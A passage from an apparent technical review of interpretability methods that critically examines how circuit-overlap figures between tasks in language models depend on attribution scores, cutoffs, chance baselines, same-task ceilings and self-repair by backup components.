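| 5% | 4 / 7 / 7 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 20 / 4 / 3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 32 / 11 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 51 / 17 / 19 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

In the 10 per cent circuits, addition shares three quarters of its components with unrelated tasks, about 14 times the uniform chance level. In the 5 per cent circuits from the same data, it shares less than a quarter, so reporting only the 10 per cent result would hide how much measured sharing depends on the cutoff.

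The peak occurs because this model has only 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores nearly all of them higher than any head, so they enter circuits first, and a circuit at 10 per cent holds about 24 components. Two random draws of 24 and 23 blocks from the 26 would overlap by about 0.8, more than the observed 0.74. However, the other tasks' circuits include about two heads each on average, and allowing for those heads lowers the chance level to 0.71.

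The circuit sizes largely determined this result. The addition circuit contains 24 MLP blocks, and the others contain about 21 on average. Two sets of these sizes drawn from 26 blocks must share between 19 and 21 blocks, so the Jaccard overlap had to fall between about 0.69 and 0.82 regardless of the tasks.

Above 10 per cent, all the blocks are already included, so only heads are added. The raw overlap falls, but the evidence for sharing gets stronger. At 20 per cent, the addition circuit shares about 7 of its 17 heads with the average other circuit, compared with between one and two expected by chance. At 30 per cent, it shares about 25 of 42, compared with 9 by chance. Random selection within each component type doesn't explain these shared heads, though they may well be heads that the model uses for everything.

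Llama-3.2-3B, which has 700 components including 28 MLP blocks, reaches the same point at a lower cutoff. At 5 per cent, its addition circuit has 34 components and contains every MLP block in the model. It shares 16 components with the average other circuit, for an overlap of 0.36, and the matched chance level is also 0.36. At 10 per cent the overlap dips to 0.29, before rising to 0.50 at 30 per cent. So moving from 5 to 10 per cent raises the overlap sharply in Gemma and lowers it in Llama, mainly because the two models have different proportions of heads and blocks. (Qwen3-4B fits less neatly, since its overlap for addition is already 0.57 at 1 per cent.)

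Matching random draws on component type doesn't remove every general effect. In the Gemma 2 models at 10 per cent, Li and Subramani found identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI, each with 21 MLP blocks and one head. Random draws would share about 17 of the 21 blocks and would almost never match exactly. But these models get every IOI problem right and only 57 to 64 per cent of the Boolean problems, where guessing would give about half. A task the models can barely do is unlikely to have the same specific mechanism as one they do perfectly. More likely, the five MLP blocks left out of both circuits matter little for either task, and perhaps for any task.

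### The same sweep with other scores and units

With RelP, the overlap for addition in Gemma 2 2B, calculated in the same way, rises from 0 at 1 per cent to 0.14, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.32 as the cutoff increases, without peaking. At 10 per cent, the overlap is 0.27 with RelP and 0.74 with EAP-IG. The RelP figure is nevertheless better evidence of sharing, because RelP's circuits contain fewer MLP blocks and the matched chance level is only about 0.11.

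Across all 15 pairs of tasks, the mean component-level overlap under EAP-IG lies between 0.36 and 0.80 for every model when K is at least 5 per cent. Li and Subramani describe it as stable, which is true in that it never falls to the low values they found for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the average over all six tasks rises from about 0.50 at a K of 5 per cent to 0.77 at 10 per cent, then falls to 0.58 at 20 per cent.

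The consensus threshold, P, has a large effect on RelP's overlap. With K at 10 per cent, mean overlap falls from about 0.38 at P = 50 per cent to nearly zero at P = 100 per cent, where a component must appear in every example's circuit. RelP's circuits shrink quickly as P rises, and some become empty, although a strict threshold might be expected to keep the components that the model always needs. Li and Subramani leave out pairs in which both circuits are empty, but a pair with one empty circuit has an overlap of zero. Part of the fall may therefore reflect empty circuits rather than tasks that have nothing in common.

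Mean neuron-level overlap is low, at most 0.12 for any model at any K or P. Li and Subramani conclude that neuron circuits overlap only between closely related tasks, and neuron circuits are also more specific to their tasks in ablation tests. But Jaccard overlap exaggerates the separation because the circuits differ so much in size.

In Gemma 2 2B at K = 10 per cent, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons. The consensus rule leaves 173 neurons in the hard ARC circuit and 6,874 in the CopyColors circuit. The Jaccard overlap of these two circuits can be at most 0.025, which would require the smaller to lie wholly inside the larger. This maximum averages about 0.27 over all 15 pairs. A mean overlap of 0.12 is therefore closer to the maximum than it seems, and it isn't comparable with a component-level overlap of 0.74 between circuits of nearly equal size.

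Li and Subramani's phrase "barely overlap" fits the Jaccard index but not containment. The hard ARC circuit, the smallest of the six, lies almost entirely inside the easy ARC circuit. The published counts imply that it also shares an average of about a fifth of its neurons with each of the other four. If neurons were chosen uniformly at random, the share would be about 1.3 per cent. Some of the excess may come from the circuits favouring the same layers.

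### Graph algorithms and the choice of score

The choice of attribution score also changes edge-level circuits. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, a model that passes messages between the points of a graph, on seven standard algorithms at once. Three use link lengths: Dijkstra's and Bellman–Ford, which find shortest paths, and Prim's, which connects every point with the least total link length. Three others involve depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying the next. The seventh is breadth-first search.

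They scored the 99,712 connections between neurons in four ways: EAP, EAP-IG with 20 steps, the size of each connection's weight, and WeightGrad, which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. Their circuits consist of complete paths from input to output. The algorithm takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, adds the best-scoring path through it, and repeats this K times. At K = 500, each circuit contains less than 1 per cent of the connections.

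He and colleagues measured overlap with a weighted Jaccard index, in which each connection counts in proportion to the size of its weight $W_{ij}$:

$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in A\cap B}|W_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)\in A\cup B}|W_{ij}|}$$

A few strong connections can dominate the weighted Jaccard index. If two circuits share one connection of weight 5 and each also has ten unshared connections of weight 0.1 each, their ordinary Jaccard overlap is 0.05 and their weighted overlap is 0.71.

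EAP, EAP-IG and WeightGrad all showed substantial overlap among the three algorithms that use link lengths and among the three related to depth-first search. EAP and EAP-IG gave stronger overlap among the algorithms that use lengths, while WeightGrad showed the depth-first group at a lower K than the other two methods did. A researcher who used one method and one value of K could easily have reported only one of the two groups.

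The formulas may explain the difference. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a weight is the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the slope at the receiving neuron. EAP instead uses the change in that activation between the clean and corrupted inputs. Like zero ablation, WeightGrad can therefore give a high score to a connection that carries the same signal on every input, while EAP gives it a score of zero.

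The way the inputs were corrupted may also explain some of the overlap. He et al. corrupted the inputs for all three length-based algorithms identically, by removing the starting point, the positions and the lengths. Two of them, Dijkstra's and Bellman–Ford, also have the same inputs and the same correct output. The depth-first result is harder to explain this way, because the inputs for depth-first search were corrupted like those for breadth-first search, not like those for the two related tasks.

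The evidence for sharing is much stronger in a smaller network trained on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search. The circuit had only 11 of 18,432 connections, so the researchers could read the weights directly. The network determined whether a point was reachable by multiplying the point's computed distance by −0.29 and adding 2.65. The researchers could therefore establish without an overlap score that breadth-first search had no mechanism of its own.

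### A performance cutoff for numbers and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, used a performance target to compare three tasks in GPT-2 small: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. They replaced activations with their mean over corrupted prompts, in which random members of the same type break the sequence ("1 2 3" becomes "8 1 4"). The corrupted prompts still contain numbers, so components that only detect numbers should drop out of the circuit.

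They started with every component in the circuit and tried removing one at a time, from the last layer to the first and then back again. They kept a component if removing it would bring the logit difference below 80 per cent of the full model's. They then pruned edges by the same rule.

An 80 per cent performance cutoff equalises the circuits' performance rather than their size or effect. On their own tasks, the circuits for numerals, number words and months score 81.0, 81.1 and 80.3 per cent. The search can remove components until the score has fallen by 20 per cent. Early on, it can remove a component that lowers the score by 5 per cent, but once the score has fallen to 81, it has to keep the same component. Which minor components stay in a circuit therefore depends on when the search reaches them, and so does any measure of overlap that counts all components equally.

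Lan and colleagues based their main claim on components that are less exposed to this problem. They call a head important if removing it from the circuit lowers performance by at least 20 per cent on average. In most orders of removal, removing such a head would use up the whole budget, unless another head can take over. Four heads met this standard on all three tasks. One, 0.1, detects repeated tokens in general. The other three form the proposed shared sub-circuit: 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, 7.11 passes information about them to the last token, and 9.1 promotes the next member. Removing any of these three lowers performance by between 28 and 73 per cent, depending on the task.

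They also ran each task with the other tasks' circuits.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit are also in the number-words circuit, so containment is close to 1, but the numerals circuit scores only 48 per cent on number words. The months task scores higher with either of the other circuits than with its own. This is possible because the search kept removing components from the months circuit until its score was close to 80 per cent, even if a larger circuit would have scored higher.

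The IOI circuit is a useful control. The version Lan and colleagues ran contained every MLP block and head 0.1, but none of the three sequence heads, and it failed on all three tasks. The MLP blocks that all these circuits use are evidently not enough to continue a sequence. A count of shared components would have weighted the blocks and heads equally.

### Reporting the whole curve

One remedy is to report overlap at every cutoff. This prevents researchers from choosing the cutoff that gives the most striking figure, and it reveals results like the Gemma peak. It can also show whether one pair of tasks overlaps more than another at every circuit size, which is a more robust finding than any single percentage.

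Each point on an overlap curve needs a chance level, and the choice of chance level can reverse the curve's interpretation. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the raw overlap peaks at 10 per cent, but the excess over matched chance is still rising when the sweep ends at 30 per cent. The excess is −0.05 at 5 per cent, 0.03 at 10, 0.15 at 20 and 0.26 at 30. It must eventually fall to zero, because at K = 100 per cent both circuits are the whole network, so the observed overlap and the chance overlap are both 1.

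The usual curve also uses the same K for both tasks, so it never compares a small circuit for one task with a large circuit for the other. If numerals need few components and number words need those plus many more, a grid with a separate cutoff for each task would show that the number-word circuit contains the numeral circuit, while a single curve might not. Researchers could also compare the smallest circuits that reach the same faithfulness, although the sizes of these circuits depend on the search method.

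Another approach is to drop the cutoff. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps a score for each of the more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B and compares two tasks by the rank correlation of their scores. Sun applied this to 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. Grouping the problems by mechanism still requires a threshold for the correlation. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds fall into one group. At 0.6 there are about five groups, and as the threshold approaches 1, every kind is in its own group.

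Sun supports the five families with a two-dimensional map of the scores, which shows the same groups without depending on the threshold. Sun still uses a cutoff, but applies it to the similarity between tasks instead of to the edges. Rank correlation also gives the order of thousands of negligible edges as much influence as the order of the few that matter most.

Curves and correlations still depend on the attribution score. EAP-IG and RelP give differently shaped curves for the same tasks in the same model, and agreement across cutoffs doesn't show which score is more accurate. He and colleagues' fourth score, the raw size of each weight, is an extreme case because it ignores the task. It produces identical circuits for all seven algorithms, so their overlap is 1 at every cutoff.

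## How much a task's circuit overlaps with itself

The overlap between two tasks' circuits is hard to interpret without a floor, which is the overlap expected by chance, and a ceiling, which is the overlap between circuits extracted separately for the same task. Suppose the circuits for two tasks have a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. If extracting the circuit for one of those tasks twice, from different prompts or with different random seeds, also gives an overlap of 0.25, then that figure, though it seems low, is about as high as the method could have given for any pair of tasks.

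In a hypothetical network, many edges do the same job, and each extraction keeps a random 100 of the edges that a task can use. If a task can use 250 edges, two extractions for it share 40 on average, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 40/160, or 0.25.

| Edges each task can use | Edges both tasks can use | Same-task Jaccard | Cross-task Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 250 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
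| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.33 |

The tasks in the top row use exactly the same edges and those in the bottom row have only half in common, but the bottom row has the higher cross-task overlap. Ranking by the last column alone would therefore put these two rows in the wrong order. Dividing the number of edges shared between tasks by the number shared within a task corrects this, giving 40/40, 20/40 and 50/100. The correction is exact here only because every usable edge is equally likely to enter the circuit, which isn't true of real methods.

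### Two attribution methods on one task

Circuits that different methods find for the same task can overlap less than circuits for different tasks. In Li and Subramani's comparison, the average overlap between component circuits is 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP on the same task, and 0.56 for EAP-IG on two different tasks.

EAP-IG and RelP rank components quite differently, with a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for the same example. EAP-IG selects more components from early layers. It also selects more MLP blocks, which makes its circuits for different tasks alike, while RelP's circuits contain more attention heads.

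The 0.23 comes from comparing two methods and the 0.56 from comparing two tasks under one method, so the 0.23 isn't strictly a ceiling for the 0.56. Running EAP-IG twice on the same task with different examples would give a proper ceiling. The reversal does show that much of the 0.56 depends on EAP-IG and not on the models alone.

A useful control would compare EAP-IG's circuit for one task with RelP's circuit for another. If the overlap were also about 0.23, the only components both methods find would be ones that turn up for every task. A much lower overlap would mean that both methods find some components specific to the task.

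As expected, the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlap more (0.16) than neuron circuits for different tasks do (at most 0.12 on average). The margin is small, but the reversal seems to occur only with heads and MLP blocks, where a few blocks dominate.

### The same method on other examples

Gradient-based scores can be very repeatable if the prompts are alike. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied whether a model expects a living agent or an inanimate cause after a phrase like "The bridge was inspected by the" or "The bridge was flooded by the". They ran EAP-IG on three samples of 500 prompt pairs in each of four models. Circuits from different samples had a Jaccard overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. The circuits kept between 1.7 and 13 per cent of the edges, so the overlap expected by chance is at most 0.07.

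All of these prompts follow one template, and the researchers used only pairs that the model got right by a clear margin. Agreement could be lower on a more varied task. Even on a single task, small changes matter for plain EAP. Chen and colleagues, whose ACDC runs on IOI varied with the order of the heads, also ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The circuits overlapped less as they kept more edges. Random circuits would do the opposite, so the highest-scoring edges must be fairly stable and the ones further down the ranking much less so. (These EAP circuits also performed rather poorly on the task.)

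Li and Subramani's reuse score is the share of a single example's circuit that also appears in the task's consensus circuit. With the consensus threshold at 50 per cent, the median score for components was 88.6 per cent under EAP-IG and 78.4 per cent under RelP. For neurons, it was about 4 per cent under either method.

The high component figures are weaker evidence of agreement in the Gemma 2 models, again because of the MLP blocks. A consensus circuit with 21 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks would contain, on average, about 81 per cent of a random selection of blocks. The large number of MLP blocks in the circuits partly explains why they agree across examples, as it does for their agreement across tasks.

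A neuron consensus circuit leaves out about 96 per cent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit, so the low overlap between tasks is measured only on the small part that recurs across examples. Most differences between examples' neurons are therefore unrelated to the task.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses same-task overlap as a check on cross-task overlap. The researchers traced circuits for five kinds of judgment, including whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing and how many stars a review deserves. In Gemma-3-12B, with 200 edges per circuit, any two tasks shared roughly half or more of their components. The researchers then split each task's data in half and extracted a circuit from each half. These two circuits overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks did.

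The paper correctly concludes that sampling noise doesn't produce the shared part, though noise would mostly lower an overlap anyway. Where split-half overlap only equals cross-task overlap, the circuits for two different judgments look as similar as circuits from two samples of the same judgment. Split-half overlap probably slightly understates the ceiling on measured overlap, because each half contains only half the prompts.

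We can't tell from near-ceiling overlap what the tasks have in common. Every prompt in the comparison asked for a rating from 1 to 5, so some of the shared edges may only handle ratings. Rewording the instructions left the circuits about as similar as circuits found from two halves of the data, but renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, circuits for different tasks had less overlap in their edges but still used largely the same components. The paper attributes this to several equivalent routes between the components.

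### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues went further and tried to make a task's circuits differ. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep while it sets all the others to zero. Once it has found one circuit, they run it again with an added penalty for choosing the same edges:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}p_e$$

Here $R$ is the set of edges already found, $E$ is the set of all edges, $p_e$ is roughly the probability of keeping edge $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the training objective rewards a circuit that does the task, has few edges, and makes the model fail the task when removed.

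On IOI in GPT-2 small, a search designed to avoid shared edges gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both choose the right name every time. They share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1 per cent. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9 per cent, so the observed overlap is about twice the chance level, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Some of the excess may come from both circuits favouring the same parts of the network, and some from edges that are hard to do without.

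The 4.1 per cent overlap shows how different two working circuits can be, but they are usually more alike. Without the penalty, two runs with different seeds overlapped by 18.5 per cent on IOI and by 20 to 26 per cent on eight other datasets. Researchers don't normally add such a penalty when they compare two tasks, so the relevant ceiling for this method is about 20 per cent. If DiscoGP circuits for two tasks overlapped by 15 per cent, that would be about three-quarters of the maximum.

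Chen and colleagues also ran the search twenty times. The twenty IOI circuits all shared 20 edges without the penalty and 11 with it. An intersection can only shrink as runs are added, so these small numbers are weaker evidence against a common core than they seem. Twenty random circuits of about 1,000 edges each would have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 15,000 different edges. The IOI circuits covered only 6,560 without the penalty and 7,382 with it, so the search repeatedly selected edges from a limited part of the network.

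The three-edge IOI circuit came from these intersections. The researchers kept the edges that many runs shared, found that 11 of them were enough for over 90 per cent accuracy, and tried every smaller subset. When they barred DiscoGP from using the three edges, it couldn't find a circuit that got more than 80 per cent of IOI prompts right. It could when they split IOI by the order in which the two names first appear and searched for a circuit for each half. The edges therefore seem to matter for handling both orders with one circuit, and a researcher who defined the task more narrowly might not find them.

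Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. This drop is hard to explain. One of the edges carries the output of head 10.7 directly to the model's output, and another supplies that head's value input. Once the first is removed, the second can affect the answer only through the MLP block in the same layer as the head and the components of the last layer.

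### A proof with strong assumptions

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that tasks should have several different circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. There are far more possible sets of edges than distinguishable sums, so two different sets must have nearly the same effect. With enough sets, some pair with nearly the same effect must also share few edges.

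This argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but not necessarily with the full model. To show agreement with the full model, the proof assumes that every circuit it considers has logits close enough to the full model's to give the same answers, which is much of what it needs to establish. The guarantee also can't apply to more than 77 prompts in GPT-2 small when each prompt has two names. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 in total, so there are fewer than $2^{156}$ possible circuits, and the number of distinguishable results in its bound at least doubles with every logit that the circuits have to match. The experiments are much better evidence for multiple circuits than the theorem.

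### The loss function moves the ceiling

The ceiling also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues on IOI with several seeds. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.340 when the mask had to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, and 0.064 when it only had to get the answer right. On a task about completing Python documentation, the figures were 0.344 and 0.109.

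Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution forces the circuit to keep edges that have little to do with the task. If so, the same edges would tend to enter the circuits for other tasks too. Switching to the full-distribution loss could then raise both same-task and cross-task overlap without making the comparison between tasks more informative.

The low overlap between CodeLlama's circuits for two ways of prompting the same logic problems may partly reflect variation between seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues found those circuits with the full-distribution loss, and their Jaccard overlap is 0.35, close to the 0.340 that two seeds can give for a single task in GPT-2 small. The comparison is only suggestive, because the model and the task are different and 0.340 is a minimum rather than an average. Running CodeLlama's instruction prompts again with another seed would show how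 much its circuit changes when the prompts stay the same.

### Why the nodes overlap when the edges don't

The two IOI circuits that share 4.1 per cent of their edges share 64.2 per cent of their nodes. This is partly because both circuits include most of the model's nodes (67.7 and 73.0 per cent), and random sets of those sizes would share 54 per cent. A circuit can include most of the nodes while leaving out 96 per cent of the edges because a node belongs to a circuit if any of its edges does, and GPT-2 small averages about 400 edges per node, counting each head as one node.

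The node overlap is therefore only about 10 percentage points above chance. It also adds little to the edge overlap expected by chance. Drawing each circuit's edges at random from those that connect its own nodes would give roughly 57 shared edges and a Jaccard overlap of about 2.4 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent if the edges were drawn without regard to nodes.

Chen and colleagues interpret the gap between node and edge overlap as evidence that the circuits differ in how information flows between components. But many of the edges may be interchangeable, like the inputs to an OR gate, so a later head would compute the same thing whichever of them a circuit keeps.

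### A core that recurs in Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different edges mean different computations. In its main task, a model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and must predict the next word. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a fifth set that followed natural frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

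| Pythia model | Same band, different samples | Different bands | Ratio | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The overlap between bands falls from 0.763 in the smallest model to 0.366 in the largest. The overlap within a band falls almost as fast, so the ratio of the two hardly changes. The drop between bands therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models handle rare and common words more separately. Larger models have more edges, and ACDC keeps a smaller share of them.

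The small gap between the columns is statistically reliable, so ACDC responds to word frequency, but the extra edges don't seem to do anything specific to a frequency band. The researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a core and added the edges found only in one band. Accuracy rose on every band, and the average gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the edges. Adding the same number of random edges helped very little. Circuits from one sample also worked about as well on another sample from the same band as on their original sample, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

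Between 57 and 82 per cent of the core edges appeared in all three samples, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of the band-specific ones. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because an edge that ACDC selects easily will tend to appear in every condition and every sample. If ACDC selects one edge with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.25, regardless of band, the first will appear in all three samples 73 per cent of the time and the second less than 2 per cent. A model that ignores frequency can therefore produce figures close to those observed.

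The core edges, those found in all five conditions, recovered on their own 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, which often fails at the task. An edge can therefore be useful and still be missing from some of the circuits.

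As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the trained models. The same tests showed differences in both structure and function, so they can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clear.

### Variants of one task

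A ceiling also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, or in the active or passive voice. They used EAP-IG to extract a circuit for each variant, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and tested each circuit on related variants. This gave 136 pairs across three models.

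| How the two circuits transfer | Pairs | Median Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap barely distinguishes these groups. Pairs that transfer in only one direction overlap as much as pairs that transfer in both, and even circuits that fail on each other's prompts share far more edges than the 2.6 per cent expected by chance. The lowest group contains only seven pairs, and 101 of the 136 pairs come from one task, entity binding, so the medians mostly reflect that task.

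In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlap by 0.60 to 0.76, but the circuits for the first and eighth positions overlap by only 0.41. The circuit for the first position scores 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues take results like this as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. If a dataset mixes prompts that use different mechanisms, the circuit found from it may combine them.

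If two variants of entity binding can overlap by only 0.41, a similar overlap between entity binding and another task would be hard to interpret. The tasks might be related, or one dataset might contain more questions about early positions. A split-half test wouldn't reveal the problem, because both halves would contain the same mixture of positions.

### Many circuits or noisy selection

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many equally valid circuits for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also describes many interchangeable sets of edges, but treats them as the extraction method's imperfect samples of one computation. Both studies found a few edges that nearly every run selects and a larger group that changes from run to run. They disagree mainly about how much the changing edges matter.

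The IOI experiment gives some evidence that the two circuits share a computation. Removing the circuit of 1,158 edges leaves 93 per cent of the other circuit's edges in place, but the model then gets only 46 per cent of prompts right. If the second circuit were an independent way of doing the task, the model might still be able to do it. The few shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the rest of the damaged network may interfere with the second circuit, which works when everything else is set to zero. The search also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model, so the result is not conclusive. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation.

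If each task has many valid circuits, finding that two tasks share certain edges shows only that one circuit for each task contains them. A different pair of circuits might share more or fewer edges. Researchers could therefore report a range, running the search across tasks once with a penalty for overlap and once with a reward for it. Edges that remain in both circuits however heavily the search penalises them would be strong candidates for edges that both tasks need.

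If the variation is mostly noise, it makes more sense to extract each circuit several times and compare the edges that recur. In Pythia-1.4B, the sets of edges selected under at least three of the five conditions have a Jaccard overlap of 0.66 with one another, compared with 0.37 for single circuits from different bands. But a majority rule can discard real parts of the mechanism. If three edges are interchangeable and each run keeps one of them at random, each will appear in about a third of the runs, too few to meet the majority threshold. Two tasks that both depend on that group would then appear to share none of its edges.

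Gradient rankings avoid some of this problem because they can include every high-scoring member of an interchangeable group, not just one. This may be one reason Punzo and colleagues found such stable circuits. However, the resulting circuits are less efficient. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered at most about 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered at least 79 per cent. A highly repeatable method can also be wrong, as the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP shows.

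Same-task overlap provides a ceiling for judging some of the earlier cross-task figures. Mondorf and colleagues got the same mask from every random seed, so seed noise doesn't explain the low overlaps, 0.20 to 0.30, between most of their string-editing circuits. Merullo and colleagues extracted only one circuit each for IOI and Colored Objects, so their 78 per cent overlap can't be compared with a same-task figure. That comparison matters less for a high overlap than for a low one, because random variation between runs mostly lowers overlap. A bias that favours the same heads on every task would raise it, and repeating the extraction with the same method wouldn't reveal that bias.

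## Backup components and self-repair

Ablation can bias a circuit in a way that repeating the extraction won't reveal. When a researcher removes a component, later components often compensate, so the model's performance drops by less than the removed component was contributing. That component may then fall below the cutoff on a task that relies on it. The compensating components may enter the circuit instead, even if the model hardly used them for the task before the ablation.

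### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found this problem in 2022 while checking their IOI circuit for gaps. They mean-ablated all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the heads that copy the recipient's name. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

They searched the damaged model again and found other heads that now had a large direct influence on the answer. The main contributors were heads that had already slightly favoured the right name before the ablation. The researchers kept eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2 per cent, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They named these heads backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally and two mainly attend to the repeated name.

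Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so ablating the name movers can't have changed what these two heads output. It can only have changed how later parts of the model used that output. "Backup" therefore describes a head whose effect grew, whether or not its output changed.

Another part of the compensation came from the circuit's two negative mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lowered the correct name's logit less after the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) divided each later head's change in contribution by the total change, and attributed 39 per cent of the compensation to these two heads. Their suppression depends on the name movers' output, so it weakens when the name movers are ablated.

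### Direct and total effects

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 could compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They named the effect after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off.

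Their measurements rest on a distinction between two effects. Let $z$ be a component's normal output, $z'$ its replacement, and $M(z)$ the outputs of all the other components when this one outputs $z$. If $L$ is the logit of the model's top prediction, the direct and total effects of the replacement are

$$\text{DE} = L(z', M(z)) - L(z, M(z)),\qquad \text{TE} = L(z', M(z')) - L(z, M(z))$$

The direct effect (DE) of removing a component is the change in the logit when every other component is held at its normal output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect (TE), which includes the other components' responses. Self-repair is the difference, $\text{TE} - \text{DE}$. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then DE is −0.5, TE is −0.2, and later components have repaired 0.3.

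McGrath and colleagues resample-ablated whole attention and MLP layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Instead, later layers partly compensated. On one prompt, for example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that logit.

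The source of the response to ablation changes with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations of early layers, much of the response came from later attention layers that contributed more to the logit. After ablation of layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less. This matters when comparing tasks because only the attention layers resemble backups, since the MLP layers were already affecting the answer before the ablation.

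### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are much larger than the units in most circuits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using general training text rather than a narrow task. It focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so its prediction improved when the head was removed.

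Part of the repair came from arithmetic at the end of the network. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the size is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

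Suppose that removing a head with a direct contribution of 0.5 raises $S/S'$ to 1.02. An original logit of 15 would fall by 0.21, and an original logit of 5 would fall by 0.41. With a cutoff of 0.3, the head would enter the circuit for the task with the logit of 5 but not for the task with the logit of 15, although it contributes the same amount to both. A logit difference is usually much smaller than the logit itself, so this should affect IOI-style measurements less.

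Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can shrink the residual stream most, or keeping the normalisation fixed during ablation.

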